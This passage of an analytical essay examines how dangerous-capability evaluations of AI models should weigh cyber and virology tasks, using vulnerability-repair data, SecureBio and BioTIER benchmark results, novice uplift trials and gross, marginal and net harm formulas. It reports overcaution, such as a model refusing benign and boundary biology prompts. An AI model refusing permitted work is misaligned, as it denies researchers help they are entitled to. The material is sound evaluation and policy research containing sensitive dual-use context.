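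If the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, it would have risen from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Mosk, by contrast, found no rise in the number of exploited flaws at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview. The overall increase doesn't necessarily mean twice as much harm, since attackers may be making the same number of attacks with a wider choice of flaws. But it is hard to see these figures as evidence that defenders' position is improving.

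Repair is much slower than discovery. Anthropic has used its models to scan important open-source software, and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and that this human work was the bottleneck. By 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

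VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure", but most of the 37,966 findings are unconfirmed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. The 217 repairs amount to 0.6% of all the findings and 3.6% of the confirmed ones.

Even 3.6% is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The ledger is also slow to register progress. VulnCheck itself found 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Maintainers have also had little time to deal with the most recent reports. But if the true rate were five times as high, it would still be only 18%. In the earlier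 model of a program with 100 flaws, attackers gain when both sides get better at finding flaws if the repair rate is 50% or less.

Confirmed flaws may also be less useful to maintainers than the word "confirmed" suggests. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. This is one project, and its maintainers may be unusually strict, but six of 25 is far below the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed.

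Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous, though attackers have also had less time to use the recent ones. The count also can't include flaws that Anthropic has found but not made public, which an attacker with a similar model could use before anyone repairs them.

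Limiting a model to vetted defenders gives maintainers some time to fix flaws, but perhaps not enough. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months in security skills. The institute cautions that this estimate may not hold for the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If it does, a freely available model could by November be able to find a flaw that a restricted model found in April.

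### Which way each task leans

Repairing a known flaw and checking that an update won't break anything are clearly mainly defensive skills, because an attacker has little use for either. Among these tests, BountyBench's Patch task most closely matches these skills.

Turning a flaw into full control of a machine is more useful for attack than for defence. So is carrying an intrusion through a company's network, especially when the task rewards stealing passwords or avoiding detection. Defenders do both in penetration tests, where they attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need AI with these skills to predict how attackers will behave. That is a good reason to let some defenders have such AI, but most repairs don't require these skills. For example, a developer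 could fix Lunary without deleting anybody's project, but an attacker has to make the attack work to gain anything from it.

ExploitGym isolates this step quite well, because it gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and asks it to use the flaw to run unauthorised code. A heavy weight on such tasks would penalise defensive work less than the same weight on a task like Detect, which combines finding a flaw with exploiting it.

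Reproducing a reported flaw favours neither attack nor defence. It is the first step of an attack, but it is also how a maintainer separates real reports from false ones, and checking reports is now a serious bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues describe their Exploit task as the work an organisation does to confirm a bug bounty report. An evaluator could split that task in two, with one score for showing that the flaw is real and another for doing damage with it.

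Finding unknown flaws is neither offensive nor defensive by itself, since attackers and defenders both need to do it and its effect depends on how many flaws defenders repair. This makes it harder to use CWE-bench as a purely defensive test. An agent has to find a flaw that nobody has described before it can repair it, so a model that passes 67% of the tasks has shown considerable skill that an attacker could use. An evaluator can estimate how much of the score depends on finding flaws by rerunning the tasks with the flaws' locations supplied. If the pass rate rises from 67% to 95%, finding the flaws was the main obstacle. If it barely changes, most of the failures were in the repair.

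## Virology: sorting tasks by how narrowly they serve harm

With software, evaluators can test attack and repair on the same code, because a maintainer can fix the flaw that an attacker would exploit. But nobody can patch a virus that is already spreading, and developing a vaccine against it is a separate and much longer project. In virology, evaluators can instead sort tasks by how narrowly they serve harm, from skills that every biologist uses to ones that almost nobody but an attacker needs. Giving the narrowest tasks heavy weights would penalise little useful work, but it is less clear that those tasks account for most of the danger.

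### Where vaccine work and misuse part

Vaccine developers and people trying to make a weapon both have to grow and alter viruses, keep cells alive outside the body, and measure how much virus they have. Both may also use reverse genetics, producing a virus from its genetic sequence instead of from a sample.

A vaccine developer usually weakens the virus or uses only a piece of it, then runs safety trials, seeks approval and manufactures the product openly. An attacker wants the virus to stay dangerous, and must secretly obtain restricted materials, produce enough of the virus and release it. A vaccine developer has little use for answers to questions about evading controls or choosing targets.

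Other questions stay ambiguous however specific they get, such as which mutations would let a virus escape immunity.

### Three tests, from ordinary to high-concern

In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three tests that can be roughly ranked by how narrowly they serve harm.

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers practical techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs and excludes specialised virology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions on virology methods with dual-use potential, such as isolating viruses and troubleshooting experiments. It excludes both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers similar laboratory work, but only for a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse.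 SecureBio says its tests measure distinct capabilities that matter for misuse.

Even the HPCT stops at laboratory work, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help with releasing a pathogen.

For comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of human experts who could use the internet but not AI.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
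|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (ordinary) | 56.2% | 32.5% | 23.7 | 1.7 |
| VCT (dual-use methods) | 52.0% | 22.2% | 29.8 | 2.3 |
| HPCT (high-concern pathogens) | 64.7% | 31.0% | 33.7 | 2.1 |

The tests differ in difficulty, and experts also found the VCT hardest, so the first column doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is best at the most worrying work. GPT-5.5's lead over experts is largest on the HPCT if measured by the gap between their scores, but largest on the VCT if measured by the ratio. Both comparisons are rough, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the VCT includes images while the other two tests are text-only.

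The ladder is more useful for comparing models. If a new model improves only on the HPCT, and not on biology in general, an evaluator should look for a specific cause, such as new training data about those pathogens.

The VCT can still measure such improvements. When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it in 2025, the best model scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, still well below the maximum.

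Some newer tests measure skills that are even less specific to causing harm. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one evaluation in which models predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and another in which they invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI justifies the second partly by arguing that scientific creativity could open up dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. That may well be true, but weighting creativity heavily would penalise nearly all biological research.

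### Refusals that look like ignorance

SecureBio's results also show that refusals can badly distort a capability score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. GPT-5.4 refused 35% and also did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%, and SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off.

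Suppose a model refuses a share f of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is

(1 − f) · a

If it had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere between that and

(1 − f) · a + f

Suppose two models both get 70% of the questions they answer right. One refuses 90% of the test, so it scores 7%, but its real ability could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The other refuses 35%, so it scores 45.5%, and its real ability could be anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%.

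Dropping the refused questions gives both models 70%, but the comparison is fair only if the answered questions are as hard as the refused ones. A model that answers one question in ten may be answering only the least hazardous ones.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* avoids this problem by including results for a "railfree" (or "helpful-only") version of that model.

A model can also refuse a request and still help with it. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a dual-use request, offered a safer alternative, and then worked on that alternative until it had partly solved the original task. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model scored above zero. Counting refusals as zero can therefore understate both a model's knowledge and the help a user would get from it.

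### BioTIER's three sets

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measure willingness directly. This SecureBio benchmark, released in July 2026, sorts 542 prompts by who should get an answer:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** has 249 prompts on the topics with the highest risk, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse these prompts from nearly everyone.
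- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts on matters such as general virus engineering. Models should refuse them for the public but answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** has 144 prompts that models should answer for anyone. Of these, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary, such as general questions about how vaccines work or the history of weapons programmes.

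Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to be included. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, since experts would have had to drop or rewrite any prompt they couldn't agree on.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models came out. On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, refusing about 34. Its refusals clustered in the boundary topics, and if nearly all of them were there, it refused more than half of the 60 boundary prompts.

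Someone turned away by one model can try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and only ten prompts were usually refused by every one of the 52 models. Marshall and colleagues checked whether each answer was substantive but not whether it was correct, so these figures are an upper limit on the help available.

Refusal rates also changed within weeks, even though each model was nominally the same. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% between its first run and a second on 2 July, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Any weight that relies on a model's refusals could be out of date within a month or two.

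The main refusal score is also hard to use for setting weights because it combines the top and middle sets. A model that refused every top-set prompt and answered every middle-set prompt would score 249 / 398 = 63%. Marshall and colleagues want a model to treat a verified researcher in exactly this way, but that model would rank well below Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's original score of 67.2% could mean that it separates the two sets almost perfectly or that it refuses two thirds of each.

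Combining the sets also hides a loss of usefulness. Gemini's refusals rose by 28 points while its answers to benign prompts hardly changed, which Marshall and colleagues take as evidence that safety needn't reduce usefulness. But the benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the others, and much of what a working virologist would ask is in the middle set. One middle-set prompt is a request for help defending a vaccine project that a biosafety committee has flagged. Refusing it raises the safety score without lowering the usefulness score.

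### How much of the risk is in the middle

Marshall and colleagues argue that only a "tiny fraction" of biological information needs restricting. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram but don't measure the fraction. In the benchmark, 46% of prompts are in the top set, but that share can't be used to estimate the fraction because the experts chose how many prompts to write for each set.

The claim is very plausible if one counts publications, since biomedicine has tens of millions of articles and few of them explain how to evade controls on pathogens. It is less convincing for people who work on dangerous viruses, because a large fraction of their field could be restricted.

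The top set isn't purely harmful, either. By a rough count from the published descriptions, 134 of its 249 prompts concern operations that have little to do with making vaccines, such as acquiring restricted materials, large-scale production or finding vulnerable targets. But another 68 concern how viruses enter cells, escape immunity, carry inserted genes or acquire pandemic potential. Vaccine developers and public health agencies study all of these, though the prompts may ask about them in ways that few researchers would. Removing this knowledge from a model's training data would make the model less useful to them too, as happened when researchers filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models.

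Many prompts in the middle set look dangerous. About 43% of its 149 prompts are about isolating pathogens, engineering them in general, or reverse genetics. Another 26 prompts concern toxin engineering, including making toxins more potent. Select agents, the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most strictly, appear in 92 of the middle set's prompts (62%), compared with 82 of 249 (33%) in the top set. The middle set's share is higher partly because the experts covered every agent on the list, and it doesn't show that the middle set is riskier. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all the danger is in the top set.

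A simple model shows why the middle set could matter as much. Suppose an attack needs both laboratory work, which is mostly in the middle set, and operational steps, which are mostly in the top set. If someone manages the first with probability m and the second with probability t, independently, the chance of a successful attack is

P = m · t

If m and t are both 10%, P is 1%. A model that refuses every operational question but doubles m raises P to 2%, and so does a model that doubles t and leaves m unchanged. So the operational steps don't contribute more to the risk, even though they serve harm more narrowly.

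Restricting the top set would be enough if the operational steps were nearly impossible without AI. If t is 0.1%, doubling m raises P only from 0.01% to 0.02%. So the right weight on the middle set depends on how hard the remaining steps are for a person without the model, which BioTIER doesn't measure.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia and colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, some of the risk comes from foundational tasks, and weighting those heavily would penalise the most useful work.

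### What novices gain on a computer

Benchmarks measure what a model can do by itself, but much of the concern is whether it could help someone without training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this with 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

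Novices did much better on most tests with AI. Their scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the HPCT, and they beat the experts on both. On ordinary molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues summarise the results as AI making novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with AI to the odds without it. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. That is still a large effect, though the evidence from the written tests depends on only ten people.

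On most tests, the AI models did better alone than the novices did with them. On the MBCT, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from people copying answers they couldn't judge. That would matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, because a person in a laboratory has to notice when something has gone wrong.

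AI gave no clear advantage on one long virology task, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that this removed the part where AI would have helped most, finding the right source. The task's instructions also had problems, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that uplift could depend a lot on what the comparison group already has.

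### What novices gain in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the 153-person laboratory trial that the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited. The participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and AI models with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

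Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, so the trial found no significant overall uplift.

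With only nine successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. On cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also got further through the steps of every task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

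The clearest gain was therefore in growing cells, a skill that serves nearly all of biomedicine. A suite that weighted only narrowly harmful tasks would have missed it.

Early explanations of the small effect stressed tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned only through practice. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right.

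Better advice doesn't guarantee more success at the bench, and only another trial could measure the difference. Still, the 2025 result may not be a lasting limit. It also doesn't estimate the whole path to a weapon, because the trial provided a working laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project.

### Why biology may favour attackers

Neither study measured what defenders gain. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND examined the offence-defence balance in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). As summarised by Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, they found four asymmetries that favour attackers:

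1. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
2. Making one dangerous pathogen costs far less than protecting a population against it.
3. An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an altered one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
4. An attacker can fail many times and try again, but a single pathogen that gets through could cause a catastrophe.

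Defenders have more money and better facilities than attackers, and can work openly. Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage could shrink as the technology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

These asymmetries affect how an evaluator should treat a neutral skill. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange uses the example of protein design, which can help make a treatment about as easily as it can help make a disease worse. He argues that better protein design still helps attackers more, because the pathogen spreads by itself and the treatment doesn't.

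This is a good reason not to assume that equal technical help cancels out. But the asymmetries apply after someone has made and released a pathogen, and nearly everyone in the laboratory trial failed at an earlier stage. If most would-be attackers never get that far, vaccine developers could gain more in practice from the same skill because far more of them can use it. Roughly equal technical help therefore wouldn't settle which side benefits more.

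Vaccines are the most common reply to the RAND argument. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours. This weakens the first asymmetry less than it seems to, because design is already the quick part. If a vaccine took two days to design and 300 to test, manufacture and distribute, a model that designed it instantly would shorten the wait by less than 1%. AI could help more by speeding up trials or manufacturing, but that would need different skills from the ones SecureBio tests.

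Moulange also doubts that makers' claims are enough to show that a new biological tool will help defenders. He asks whether vaccine developers need the tool and can fit it into their work. He suggests running randomised trials with expert defenders, like the ones that measure uplift for novices. Without such trials, evaluators must weigh measured uplift for novices against benefits to defenders that are mostly hoped for.

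Detection is a more promising reply. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to help flag unusual patterns of disease and work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Moulange thinks tools that trace a pathogen to its source clearly favour defenders, because they give attackers no advantage and make attacking riskier. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a recent RAND report likewise treats preparedness as a deterrent. Deterrence should work better against governments than against people who don't care about being caught.

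Evaluators can test outbreak detection with separate tasks. A model that is good at spotting outbreaks isn't necessarily good at growing viruses, so its usefulness for detection is a weak reason to give virology methods less weight.

Protective equipment also changes the balance. Good masks and cleaner indoor air protect against airborne viruses whatever their genes, so defenders don't have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose or wait for a vaccine. RAND (2025) calls for practical ways to keep critical functions running under even the most severe biological threats. Enough masks and clean air would reduce the harm from a successful attack, which would justify lower weights on every task that helps attackers. But they wouldn't justify crediting a model for its virology skills, because making masks doesn't require them.

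## Choosing between gross, marginal and net harm

An evaluator can count all the harm a model could enable (gross harm), subtract the model's possible benefits from that harm (net harm), or count only the harm beyond what existing tools already enable (marginal harm). This choice can change which of two models looks more dangerous, even with the same test results.

### Three formulas and an invented example

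For each task, let h be the harm that success could cause, b the benefit it could bring, and p the model's success rate. Let p₀ be the success rate people can already reach with existing tools. The three scores are

gross = Σ h · p

marginal = Σ h · (p − p₀)

net = Σ (h − δ · b) · p

In the marginal score, a task counts as zero if p is below p₀. Otherwise, its effective weight is h · (1 − p₀/p), which shrinks towards zero as existing tools approach the model's performance. In the net score, δ is the realised share of benefit, the fraction of a skill's possible defensive benefit that defenders obtain in practice. If δ is 0, the net score equals the gross score. The net formula requires h and b to be in the same unit, such as dollars or deaths per year.

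Here is an invented example with two models and three tasks:

| Task | Harm weight (h) | Benefit weight (b) | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Building exploits | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Repairing flaws | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Model B is a little better than Model A at attack and much better at repair. Gross harm is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.4 for A and 6.4 for B, so B looks more dangerous. The full benefit to defenders is 5.3 for A and 8.9 for B. If they realise all of it (δ = 1), net harm is 0.1 for A and −2.5 for B, which reverses the ranking.

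The ranking flips where the two net scores are equal:

5.4 − 5.3δ = 6.4 − 8.9δ

This gives δ ≈ 0.28. Below that, B is the more dangerous model, and above it A is.

The weight on finding flaws is 4 − 5δ, which is positive when δ is below 0.8 and negative when it is above. Two evaluators who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about whether better flaw-finding makes a model more dangerous, if they use different values of δ. For any δ up to 1, building exploits adds to net harm, since its weight of 6 − δ stays positive, and repairing flaws does not.

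For the marginal score, suppose existing tools succeed at finding flaws 50% of the time and at building exploits 40% of the time. Marginal harm is then 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. The gap between the models is 1.0, as it was for gross harm, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. Unless a model falls below the baseline on some task, a marginal score can't change which of two models looks worse. It can help decide whether releasing a model would make the world more dangerous.

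### Gross harm in dollars

Gross weights are easiest to justify when a developer has to decide whether a model needs safeguards at all. They require no forecast of what defenders will do, and any error from leaving defenders out makes the decision more cautious.

The main fault of gross harm measures is that they penalise defensive skill. A model's score rises as it gets better at finding software flaws, even if every user is a maintainer. A developer that needs a low score therefore has a reason to avoid training its model on work that maintainers need.

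A recent attempt to estimate gross harm in real units comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

One paper estimates harm with and without AI and adds up the differences. The total excludes harm that would happen without AI, so it is marginal in that sense, but it does not subtract harm prevented by defensive uses. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, and compares this with $1 billion, a figure that California and New York use to define a catastrophe.

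Anterola and colleagues then test how much the missing benefits could reduce the total. About 73% of the added harm, or $49.65 billion, comes from common attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. The total would fall to $55.5 billion if defensive AI cancelled a quarter of this harm, to $30.7 billion if it cancelled three quarters, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of it.

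This suggests that an evaluator can skip estimating benefits when gross harm is far enough above the limit. But their test only counts defensive AI as cancelling harm that AI adds. Defensive AI could also reduce cybercrime that would happen anyway, which they estimate at about $500 billion a year. A 14% cut in that cybercrime would offset the entire $67.9 billion, so net harm could be positive or negative under their figures.

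The dollar amounts are also rough. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and the $500 billion figure has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate of added harm scales with that figure, so it would be about $14 billion at the low end. The $1 billion in the state laws refers to damage from a single incident, whereas most of the estimated harm comes from many small ones. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too thin to produce a number, which makes a net score for virology even harder to justify.

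### A baseline that keeps rising

The case for marginal weights is strongest when similar models are already available. If anyone can download five models that are equally good at finding flaws, withholding a sixth prevents little harm, even if its gross score is high.

The problem with marginal harm is that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose model A's developer releases it for anyone to download. Existing tools, which now include A, find flaws 60% of the time and build exploits 50% of the time, so model B's marginal harm falls from 2.0 to 1.0, although B hasn't changed.

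Small increases in marginal harm can add up over many releases. If 12 successive models raise flaw-finding from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05, each adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to marginal harm. All 12 would pass a limit of 0.5 per release, even though together they add 2.4.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope. They are most worried about open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. They accept that comparing a model with others can be informative, but argue that it shouldn't be the only comparison.

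In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) generally prefer marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, but note that the right baseline is often unclear. It could exclude current AI, include only competitors' models, or include the company's own earlier models. It could even include models that competitors haven't released yet. In that case, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

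They also recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. Reflection rated the biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model, "Limited", meaning that it doesn't materially shift the offence-defence balance or expand the range of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models compared and nearly twice the human experts' score. But every model beat the experts, and the top five were within one percentage point of one another, so Beam added little to what people could already download.

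Reflection's study of human users also compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Twenty people without science backgrounds, ten with each model, had five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

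Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The many zeros are some evidence for that, but the study couldn't measure uplift over ordinary tools because no participants worked without AI. With ten people in each group, it could also easily have missed a model that helps one novice in 20.

Reflection's argument is a reasonable defence of releasing Beam if the comparable models are as capable and as easy to misuse. It gives little support to the claim that open-weight models with this much knowledge of pathogens are safe. The next developer to make the same argument can also add Beam to the list of comparable models.

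A baseline with a fixed date avoids this. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses one, comparing harms with what people could do with tools such as those available in 2021. The criterion helps OpenAI choose which kinds of capability to track, but it doesn't lower a model's rating when competitors catch up.

Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's definitions of the cybersecurity levels have no baseline. A model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is "Critical" even if five other models can do the same. OpenAI chooses its categories by marginal harm but rates cyber skill by something closer to gross harm.

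A drawback of a fixed baseline is that, as tools improve, marginal harm measured from 2021 includes more and more harm that withholding the next model wouldn't prevent. OpenAI partly allows for this, because it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is realistic about what one company can achieve alone, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's precautions.

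An evaluator can avoid choosing by publishing marginal harm against two baselines, one without modern AI and one with the best models already available, and giving the date of each. If the first number is large and the second is small, the skill is dangerous but already widespread.

### Counting benefits from the same baseline

In cybersecurity, Reflection went further and counted benefits. It rated Beam "Limited" partly because Beam offers attackers little beyond existing tools, and partly because releasing it openly helps defenders. Both points could be true, but the first weakens the second. If comparable models already provide nearly everything Beam offers, releasing Beam adds little for defenders too.

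Some defenders could still gain more than attackers. For example, Beam might help an organisation that won't run Chinese models, because it beat the other Western open-weight models on Reflection's hacking challenges. But this argument applies only to particular defenders, and it would need evidence that they use Beam.

The invented example shows how large the error can be. Model B's marginal harm was 2.0 at first, and its full benefit is 8.9. Subtracting one from the other gives −6.9, which makes B look like an enormous gain. But suppose existing tools could already repair flaws 30% of the time. Measured from the same baseline, B's benefit is only

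5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 4.2

Net harm is then −2.2 even if defenders realise all of that benefit.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) avoided this mistake in its 2024 report on open-weight models. Its definition, quoted by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2024), covers both the additional risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models or other technologies. According to SIIA (2024), a software industry association, NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

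TechFreedom complained that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) didn't apply this analysis in the first draft of separate federal guidance on misuse. NIST's AI Safety Institute then published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the second draft's fuller guidance on how developers should weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

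The Center for Strategic and International Studies describes NIST's updated draft guidance as a marginal-risk approach. The guidance's list of things to measure includes whether a capability may also strengthen defence. However, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* presents the draft's practices as voluntary, so developers can still choose the comparison that suits them.

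### What the state laws count

California's SB 53, a law on advanced foundation models (general-purpose AI models), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law excludes risk from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

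The last condition keeps the baseline from rising with each model release. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion applies only to information, so it offers little help to a developer whose model breaks into a network by itself, even if other models can do the same.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. It probably also treats public information the same way, since legislators amended it to follow California's law closely.

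California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't subtract benefits. A model that could contribute to 60 deaths in one incident poses a catastrophic risk even if it would save thousands of lives elsewhere. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, penalises them for breaking their own framework rather than for missing a common standard. A company could therefore try to include benefits in its framework and weigh them when it decides whether to release a model.

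OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the California law, bases the decision to accept remaining risk on the scale and probability of harm and on whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't list benefits among the criteria. It does consider public availability. For both cybersecurity and biology, its lowest risk level includes help about as good as what people can get from public sources.

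### Two earlier attempts to subtract benefits

Net weights come closest to what society cares about, since few people would want to ban a skill that prevents far more harm than it causes. Their main weakness is that they depend on estimates that testing the model can't provide, especially the size of the benefit and the share that goes to defenders.

The US government faced this problem with gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, it paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016.

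Gryphon assessed both marginal harm and marginal benefit. It used outbreak simulations to estimate how much more harm a laboratory accident could do with the altered viruses than with ordinary strains. It also examined whether safer methods could deliver the same benefits, such as better vaccines or surveillance.

Gryphon estimated the risk from accidents in numbers but described the benefits mostly in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The government ended the pause in 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, in which experts judge whether the possible benefits justify the risks. Since a long, detailed study of one narrow field did not produce a net score, an evaluator with a few weeks to test a general-purpose model is unlikely to produce one.

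Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators calculated how much benefit society should receive for each expected death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used airlines' revenue to measure the benefit.

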